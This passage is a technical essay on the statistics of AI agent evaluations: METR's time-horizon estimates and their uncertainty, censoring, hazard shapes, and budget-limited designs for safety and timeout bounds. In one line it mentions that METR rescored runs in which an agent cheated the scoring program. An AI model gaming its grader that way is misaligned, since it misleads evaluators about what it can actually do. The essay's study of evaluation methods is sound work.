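METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note for METR on common misreadings of its work, Kwa says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

METR computes the 95% interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws a random sample of task families with replacement, then samples tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve to the new data set and repeats this many times. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resulting horizons. Sampling whole families matters because an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so treating the tasks as independent would make the interval too narrow.

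The upper limit is 4.2 times the estimate, while the lower limit is the estimate divided by 2.7. The upper side is wider because the suite has few tasks much longer than five hours. When a bootstrap sample leaves out several long tasks that the model failed, few failures remain to keep the curve low at long task lengths, and the 50% point shifts to a much longer task length. The estimate doesn't fall as far because the suite has many medium-length tasks that the model usually completes.

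METR makes roughly a thousand runs per model, yet this interval is about as wide, in relative terms, as the chi-square interval for a half-life based on three observed failures. More attempts at the same tasks would barely narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks in the suite.

The problem grew with the next model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses.

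### A ceiling at 16 hours

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview was the first model to reach that range. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and METR gives no precise estimates above that level.

If a model completes most of the longest tasks in the suite, its horizon should be reported as a lower bound, "at least 16 hours". A run that is cut off before it fails likewise gives only a lower bound on the time to failure. A trend fit should treat the model's horizon as censored, since plotting it at exactly 16 hours would make progress look slower than it was.

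But this bound is weaker than the one from a censored run, because "at least 16 hours" is itself an estimate, while a company still solvent on day 500 has certainly lasted 500 days. If a model completed three of the five longest tasks, the exact 95% interval for its success rate on such tasks would be 15% to 95%, so we couldn't be sure that the task length at which it succeeds half the time was longer than theirs.

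In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities that could speed up AI research were growing fast and getting harder to measure. Longer tasks would raise the ceiling on measurable horizons, but a horizon always depends on the tasks used to measure it. When METR enlarged its suite in January, it acknowledged that the change slightly altered the quantity being estimated (METR, 2026). Horizons measured with different suites are therefore not quite comparable.

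### An apparent decline in the hazard

The half-life reading implies a constant hazard. Gus Hamilton tested this by fitting Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter k below 1 for every model, meaning the hazard falls as a task goes on. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* on 4 February 2026 and withdrew his hypothesis. He gives a typical k of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

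The data don't support that last step, as Ord explains in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Each point on the curve comes from different tasks, and some tasks are harder per minute than others. Averaging tasks with different constant hazards produces a falling hazard, as pooling different agents can.

Suppose hard and easy tasks are equally common at every length. The agent has a constant hazard on each kind, with a half-life of 1 hour on hard tasks and 10 hours on easy ones.

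| Task length | Success, hard tasks | Success, easy tasks | Success, all tasks | One half-life of 2.6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 93% | 72% | 77% |
| 2.6 hours | 16% | 84% | 50% | 50% |
| 5.2 hours | 3% | 70% | 36% | 25% |
| 10.4 hours | 0% | 49% | 24% | 6% |

The pooled 50% horizon is 2.6 hours. The agent does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a single half-life of that length would predict, which is the pattern Ord took as evidence of a declining hazard. A Weibull curve through the pooled figures for 1 and 10.4 hours has a k of 0.62, almost the value he reports for real agents. No task in the example has a falling hazard, but the pooled hazard drops from 0.38 to 0.09 per hour over the first 5.2 hours because, by then, 96% of the successes come from easy tasks.

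The human figure of 0.37 has the same weakness, since it mixes tasks of different difficulty, and it also mixes people of different ability. So it isn't good evidence that people recover from mistakes better than agents do.

In METR's results, tasks of similar length differ a great deal. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each of these tasks had a 50% chance of success, six attempts would all have the same outcome on only 3% of the tasks.

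### What can identify the hazard's shape

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out exactly how little the horizon curve can tell us. In his model, task i has the success probability

pᵢ = exp(−Zᵢ (t/s)^k),

where k is the shape of the hazard within the task, s is a time scale and Zᵢ is the task's difficulty, which varies from task to task but doesn't depend on length. Zhao proves that a logistic horizon curve with slope β could come from any within-task shape k of β or more. The curve therefore sets a minimum for k and no maximum.

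If a model's published 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, β is below 1. In that case, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon on METR's curve is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, so β is about 0.6.

Repeated runs of the same task add the missing information. In the two-group example, take tasks of 2.6 hours and run each of them twice. Both runs succeed on 3% of the hard tasks (0.16²) and 70% of the easy ones (0.84²), or 36% overall. That is exactly the single-run success rate on tasks twice as long. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs both succeed on tasks of length t is always

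S(2^(1/k) × t).

With a constant hazard, k is 1 and the match comes at twice the length. It comes at more than twice the length if the hazard falls, and at less than twice if it rises.

Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's run-level data. None of his main analyses gave a 95% interval that indicated a falling hazard. For ten recent strong models in the newer release, nine of the intervals indicated a rising hazard. This result is fragile, because none of the ten intervals did when he used only tasks that people had been timed on. It also depends on runs of the same task being independent, but METR often does them in batches.

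A more basic problem is that METR never runs the same task at two lengths. We can interpret k as a change during a task only if we assume that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption and shows that we usually can't tell from end-of-task results whether it is false. If longer tasks are harder from the start, success falls faster with length, and k looks larger than it is.

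Zhao tested the assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which the first 24 steps of a 48-step chain were identical to a 24-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. With gpt-oss-20b and chains of 48 and 96 steps, the average drop was 31.5 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. The experiments show that the assumption can fail badly, but they did not use agent tasks, and a long software project may or may not make its first hour harder in a similar way.

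Checking the same run at two points avoids the assumption. If the average hazard were constant or falling, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In Zhao's first experiment, the chance of getting all 48 right was below that square by 49.5 percentage points on average, so for at least some of these chains the risk was greater in the second half. Researchers could make the same comparison on a benchmark if they recorded whether each run was still on track at a checkpoint fixed in advance.

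We therefore don't know whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they get further into METR's tasks. The claim that they become less likely to fail is unsupported, and the evidence that they become more likely to fail depends on assumptions that may be false. Ord was right that one constant half-life doesn't describe the whole suite.

### Predictions for 80% and 99% reliability

Someone who wants to delegate work usually needs more than a 50% chance of success. For that purpose, the shape of the pooled curve matters even if we can't explain it. Opus 4.6 shows how much. METR's fit gives it an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The table compares that fit with two other curves that have the same 50% horizon of 12 hours:

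| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 24-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 h 52 min | 10 min | 25% |
| METR's logistic curve | 1 h 10 min | 19 seconds | 40% |
| Weibull with the same 80% horizon | 1 h 10 min | 7 seconds | 38% |

The half-life rule would overestimate the model's 80% horizon by a factor of more than three. The logistic and Weibull curves are almost indistinguishable over the range where METR has good data, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 2.7. Ord reports a larger gap in Hamilton's separate fits, where the Weibull 99% horizon was a twentieth as long as the logistic one. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

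None of the 99% figures is very reliable. Kwa estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or unfair. If faulty scoring made 2% of the tasks impossible, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

An 80% horizon is also an average over tasks. On a particular one-hour task, the agent might succeed every time or never. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss (2026) in which the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether the curve describes a typical task or the average over all tasks. Someone with one recurring job to automate would learn more from a few trials of that job than from either figure.

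### How much the tasks and the curve matter

Critics have objected that a few long tasks can determine a strong model's result. Barry's note for METR gives an example: removing the tasks whose answers or instructions are public, about 15% of the total, cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the change comes from the five tasks in the set that were taken from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry thinks the model is simply good at this kind of problem, in which case its horizon depends heavily on how many such problems METR included.

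Fitting a logistic curve can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower and move the 50% point to longer tasks. Barry's change removed those failures, which made the slope steeper and shortened the horizon.

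Barry then tried other curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on unseen task families gives all models the same slope and puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes. METR had also mistakenly included a penalty term that made all its curves too shallow. Removing it in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

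Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They estimated the shape of the relationship from the data and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human time may be a poor guide to difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. This explanation is more natural than reading the result as a survival curve, which would mean that agents hardly ever fail between minute 2 and minute 30 of a task.

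METR's researchers accept much of this criticism. Kwa writes that the original suite had only about 170 tasks because the team put quality first, and that the lack of longer tasks was becoming a problem. Their replies are mainly about which results the criticisms affect. Barry's alternatives generally stay within METR's published intervals, which are wide because they already include uncertainty about tasks. Kwa adds that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals imply, since models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. He considers the long-run growth rate the important result, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

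These replies hold for the trend, which spans several orders of magnitude, but they are less useful for determining whether a particular model's horizon is 7 hours or 12.

### Agents that run out of tokens and people who run out of time

METR's agents work under token and time limits. METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail, so a run that reaches its limit with the work unfinished presumably counts as a failure. If the limits cut runs short, the horizon measures success within a budget, as with the timeouts in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. When an agent is stopped halfway through a ten-hour task without having made a serious mistake, T is more than about five hours, but the fit would treat T as less than ten, which would make the horizon too short.

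METR guards against this by checking after the runs whether the model had enough tokens. It also restarts runs when its own infrastructure breaks and has reviewers rescore runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program. Each published horizon would be more useful with the share of failed runs that ended at a limit, which would show how much a larger budget could change the result.

The human times also have a censoring problem, because METR uses only successful attempts to set a task's length. Suppose four people try a task, two finish in 3 and 5 hours, and two give up after 8. The geometric mean of the successful times is 3.9 hours. A Kaplan–Meier curve that treats the other two attempts as censored puts the median at 5 hours, and half the group still hadn't finished at 8. Leaving out the failed attempts is the same mistake as dropping cut-off runs, and it makes hard tasks look shorter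 than they are.

Kwa says that METR left these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, and agrees that a survival analysis would give longer task lengths. But if the reasons were unrelated to the task, the censoring was independent, which is the case survival analysis handles best. If people gave up because they were stuck, even the Kaplan–Meier estimate would be too short.

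ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47% (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong). The models' success rates stay the same, but the tasks they complete count as longer.

Noise in the human times, by contrast, tends to inflate the strongest models' horizons. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. METR therefore probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest recorded times. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though Barry can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

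METR's bootstrap includes neither effect, since it treats each task's length as known. ErnestScribbler found that adding the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by 14%, and that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would matter more, because it would shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

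## Choosing cutoffs in advance under a fixed budget

In most of the evaluations so far, cost or convenience determined the cutoffs, and the analyst had to work with them afterwards. An evaluator who hasn't started yet can choose them deliberately. With a fixed budget, that means deciding how long each run may last, how many runs to make and, if there are many different tasks, which ones to run.

### Many short runs or few long ones

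Suppose an evaluator has a budget of 6,000 simulated days and starts a new run whenever one fails or reaches its cutoff. If the agent has a constant hazard and a mean lifetime of 400 days, we should expect 6,000 / 400 = 15 failures whether the cutoff is 100 days or 500, because every day carries the same risk. The half-life estimate is therefore about equally precise with either cutoff.

Short runs then have practical advantages. They can be done in parallel, and each can use a different random seed, so the same budget covers more simulated worlds.

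Now suppose an agent can't fail in its first 200 days, perhaps because its starting cash lasts that long. After that, its hazard is constant and it lasts another 200 days on average, so its mean lifetime is also 400 days.

| Agent, mean lifetime 400 days | Failures expected, cutoff at day 100 | Failures expected, cutoff at day 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 15 | 15 |
| No risk before day 200 | 0 | about 13 |

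With the short cutoff, the evaluator sees no failures in 60 runs. The zero-failure formula gives a mean lifetime of at least 2,000 days with 95% confidence, which is five times the true mean. The formula wrongly assumes a constant hazard, and the evaluator could not discover this error from any number of 100-day runs.

Agents can fail late in business simulations, where they start with money to lose. Claude Fable 5's only bankruptcy in the July results of CEO-Bench came on day 385, so a cutoff at day 300 would have missed it.

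If failures come early, short runs produce more of them for the same exposure. In the marshmallow game, 6.2% of agents ate at the first step, while full games had about one failure per 100 steps. One-step games would therefore produce about six times as many failures per step, but they would provide no data on later steps.

Mixing run lengths is a reasonable hedge when the shape of the hazard is unknown. Ten runs of up to 500 days and ten of up to 100 also use at most 6,000 days. All twenty runs cover the first 100 days, and the ten longer ones cover days 101 to 500. The Kaplan–Meier estimator can combine the two groups, provided the evaluator assigns the lengths before the runs start.

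The best run length also depends on what the runs are for. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) examines how to divide a fixed number of search iterations when only the best result counts. Runs of 10 or 20 iterations came close to the best possible division. Runs of one iteration fell well behind as the budget grew, and runs of 30 also did worse. These results are useful for finding one strong solution, but not for estimating when an agent breaks down.

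### Dividing samples among prompts

When an evaluation covers thousands of prompts, the evaluator can give each one its own cutoff. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) does this for the number of responses a language model gives to a prompt up to and including the first one that an automatic classifier judges unsafe. If only one response in a million is unsafe and the budget is ten responses per prompt, nearly every prompt is censored.

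Their method gives each new prompt a lower bound L, calculated from the prompt alone, and aims for the first unsafe response to come no earlier than response L for 90% of prompts. It doesn't estimate the full survival curve.

A prediction model trained on other prompts produces the initial bounds. Its predictions may be wrong, so Davidov and colleagues check them on a separate set of calibration prompts and make all the bounds more or less cautious until the estimated error rate is at most 10%.

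Checking a bound of 50 takes up to 50 responses. Stopping at 30 may leave the answer unknown, and sampling more than 50 doesn't help check the bound. For each calibration prompt, the evaluator therefore samples up to f responses with probability π and none otherwise, where f is the highest bound the method would consider for that prompt. It weights each sampled prompt by 1/π so that the prompt also represents similar ones that were skipped.

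The error estimate is noisier when the average weight is high. Minimising that average within the budget gives

π = min(1, k / √f),

with k set so that the expected total cost equals the budget. A prompt that costs four times as much is half as likely to be sampled.

For example, suppose 80 prompts need 25 responses each and 20 need 400 each. Sampling them all would take 10,000 responses, but the budget is 4,000. The formula gives k = 5, so the evaluator samples every 25-response prompt and a random quarter of the 400-response prompts, for an expected total of 2,000 + 2,000 responses. The average weight is 1.6. If every prompt instead had a 40% chance of being sampled, the expected total would be the same but the average weight would be 2.5. With a 10% error rate on every prompt, the formula gives an error estimate with 38% lower variance than the uniform 40% chance does.

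### What the lower bound guarantees

The proven guarantee is somewhat weaker than 90%. With probability 1 − δ over the calibration data, the share of new prompts whose bound holds is at least

0.90 − √((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n),

where n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest possible weight. In the experiment on real prompts, n was about 19,900 and γ was 2. With δ at 5%, the guaranteed share is about 86%. Even if every weight were 1, it would take about 2,100 calibration prompts to guarantee 80%.

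The responses to one prompt may depend on one another in any way, but the prompts must be independent draws from the same population as the new prompts. The guarantee is also an average over all prompts, so a user who picks the prompts with the highest bounds can't assume that 90% of those bounds will hold.

Davidov and colleagues first tested the method on 100,000 simulated prompts. For 90% of them, the chance of an unsafe response was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and for the rest it was far lower. The method's coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget and varied less than that of the alternatives. A simpler scheme, which drew each cutoff at random regardless of the prompt, had coverage far below 90% at small budgets.

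In the next experiment, Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, completed 99,442 half-sentences from a collection designed to measure toxicity. Coverage was again close to 90%, while the uncorrected predictions were too low. The bounds rose with the budget, partly because the method caps them to keep the weights small. With an average of ten responses per prompt, even a very safe prompt couldn't get a bound above the cap of 20.

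The savings apply only to calibration. The allocation formula doesn't reduce the separate budget for training the prediction model. That training took 500 responses for each of about 49,700 prompts, or roughly 25 million of the experiment's 30 million responses. The results also assume that the toxicity classifier's verdicts are correct.

### A timeout for each agent task

In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) adapt the all-or-nothing choice to agent tasks that arrive one at a time. Before each task, their method, PROBE, predicts an upper bound U on the time to success, such as "60 steps". The goal is for 90% of tasks to succeed within their bounds. They imagine a company whose employees want to know how long an agent will need. If an employee stops a task early, the company can continue a copy in a sandbox to see whether the bound was right, but it doesn't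 have the budget to do this every time.

Let T be the step at which the agent succeeds and C the timeout. The company observes the smaller of the two and a censoring indicator Δ, which is 1 if T ≤ C and 0 if T > C. The indicator matters most when a run lasts exactly until its timeout. If the timeout is 60 and the run lasts 60 steps, Δ = 1 means that the agent succeeded on step 60, and Δ = 0 means only that it needs more than 60 steps.

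The method requires conditionally independent censoring, which means that C must be independent of T given the task description, the number of steps the employee has already run and the record of earlier tasks. The company may therefore set a longer timeout because similar tasks took a long time last week, but it may not extend one because the agent seems close to finishing. Maor Lotan and colleagues meet this condition by drawing the timeout at random. With probability π, the company continues the task until it succeeds or reaches its bound, and otherwise it doesn't continue the task. Every task must have at least a minimum chance of being continued.

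After each task, PROBE updates a caution level a:

new a = max(0, a + η × s),

where η is a small step size and s is a correction. A higher a makes the next bounds longer. The correction depends on α, the permitted share of misses (here 10%), and on ρ, the predicted chance that the task would exceed its bound. The last column takes π = 0.25 and ρ = 0.12 as an example:

| What happens | Correction s | Example |
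|---|---|---|
| The company skips the task | ρ − α | +0.02 |
| The agent succeeds within the bound | ρ(1 − 1/π) − α | −0.46 |
| The agent doesn't succeed within the bound | 1/π + ρ(1 − 1/π) − α | +3.54 |

A miss has a large effect because it also represents misses on skipped tasks. The three corrections average the true miss rate minus α, even if the prediction ρ is poor. If the true miss rate is 10%, they average zero and the caution level tends to stay where it is. If it is 20%, they average +0.10 and the bounds grow. A good prediction doesn't change this average, but it makes the corrections vary less.

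The budget limits π. With an allowance of 15 steps per task, the expected total number of steps for all tasks so far can't exceed 15 times the number of tasks, and unused steps carry over to later tasks. Within that limit, PROBE chooses the π predicted to bring coverage closest to the target.

The main test used recorded runs of software agents. The table gives averages over ten sequences of 1,000 tasks, with a target of 90%:

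| Method | Tasks within their bound | Average bound (steps) | Steps assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected predictions, every task run | 81.7% | 80 | 80,262 |
| Weighted correction, skipped tasks count as no miss | 84.2% | 85 | 15,008 |
| Weighted correction, skipped tasks count as misses | 97.4% | 258 | 13,774 |
| PROBE | 89.5% | 113 | 14,820 |

In theory, the second method should reach 90%, because heavily weighted misses make up for the skipped tasks. But the software limited the calibration setting to between 0 and 1, which cut off some of the large corrections. Counting skipped tasks as misses produced bounds averaging 258 when the maximum was 300, so they gave the user very little information. PROBE came close to the target while running only about one task in eight.

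However, the "time to success" in this test was the number of entries in each recorded run, whether or not the agent had solved the problem, so an agent that gave up after 20 entries counted as succeeding at 20. In a second test, on document retrieval, the time was the number of relevant documents for each query. Both tests show that the correction works on realistic sets of numbers, but neither shows that it can predict when an agent will succeed. A third test, on following instructions, used conversations in which a program checked for success.

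The proven guarantee is weak for 1,000 tasks. With bounds of up to 300 steps and a budget of 15, the minimum π certain to stay within budget is 0.05. At 95% confidence, the allowance for chance alone then lowers the guaranteed coverage by about 35 percentage points. The evidence that PROBE gets close to 90% coverage therefore comes from the experiments.

The budget also holds only on average. With a target of 85%, PROBE assigned a mean of 15,508 steps against an allowance of 15,000, although tasks that finish early don't use all their assigned steps. Maor Lotan and colleagues describe a version with a hard cap, which runs each task up to its bound until the budget runs out. They claim no coverage for the remaining tasks.

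They suggest using the same approach for unwanted events such as policy violations, and it would then estimate time to failure. Both methods need hundreds or thousands of varied tasks, so neither would help with three runs of one simulated company.

### Why nine runs may be enough for a benchmark score

Advice on how many times to repeat an evaluation usually comes from pass-or-fail benchmarks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software problems. They concluded that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. These figures assume a significance threshold of 0.05 and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain.

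A "run" here means one pass through all 500 problems, so 9 runs are 4,500 attempts and 36 are 18,000. The formula is

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²,

where Δ is now the gain to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the score from one pass to the next. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical σ of 1.5 points. It is this small because each score averages 500 results. A single attempt scores either 0 or 100, and with a 35% success rate its standard deviation is 48 points.

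A 500-day business simulation gives one result, not an average of 500. The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but the simulation's failure time may be censored, and uncensored failure times are usually skewed.

If the hazard is constant, we can apply the formula to the logarithm of the mean lifetime, whose standard error depends on the number of failures. Detecting a twofold difference between two agents then takes about 33 failures from each, or about 100 runs per agent if a third of runs fail. Nine runs per agent would give about three failures each, enough to reliably detect only a difference of roughly tenfold or more.

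Even without censoring, the number of runs needed depends on what the evaluator measures. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each result on a continuous scale. Most of their 584 runs repeated a few combinations of agent program and model 52 times each. Telling the combinations apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. With three runs of each, the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

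### Stopping rules that keep the analysis valid

An evaluator can safely fix a cutoff before the run starts, in the same unit as the failure times. The evaluator can also safely draw the cutoff at random. The odds may depend on the task and on earlier runs if the analysis accounts for them. Stopping a run when it fails doesn't censor it, so Davidov and colleagues can stop sampling a prompt at its first unsafe response. But they can't use nearly unsafe early responses as a reason to give a prompt extra samples.

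If a rule stops runs based on how they are going, such as when a company is short of cash, the estimate will be biased unless the analysis uses the same recorded information to weight the runs that continue. The earlier eight-company example shows this weighting.

Extending runs can cause the same bias as stopping them. Suppose ten companies reach day 500 and the evaluator continues only the five with the most cash. The survival curve after day 500 then describes only the safest half. Continuing all ten would avoid this bias because it moves the cutoff for every company, and continuing five chosen at random would avoid it too.

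Under a constant hazard, an evaluator can end the whole study after a planned exposure or a planned number of failures and still estimate the mean lifetime by dividing exposure by failures. Restarting the count after each failure and stopping at the first 1,500 days without one is a mistake, because every agent would eventually reach that point. An agent with a mean lifetime of 400 days would take about 16,600 days on average. Reporting only the last 1,500 days would support a mean lifetime of at least 501 days, while the full record would contain about 41 failures and give an estimate close to 400.

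Evaluators may also want to decide after each round which model gets more runs. *Adaptive Experimentation for Censored Survival Outcomes* (2026) warns that medical trials that adjust treatment assignments as results arrive may not account for how censoring affects the information they gain. A model whose first runs all survive needs the most further exposure because it has produced no failures, even though it may look settled. Adding runs is reasonable if all the earlier ones stay in the analysis. If the evaluator tests for a difference after every new run and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, the chance of finding a false difference is greater than 5%. The plan should therefore fix the number of tests in advance and use a stricter threshold for each.
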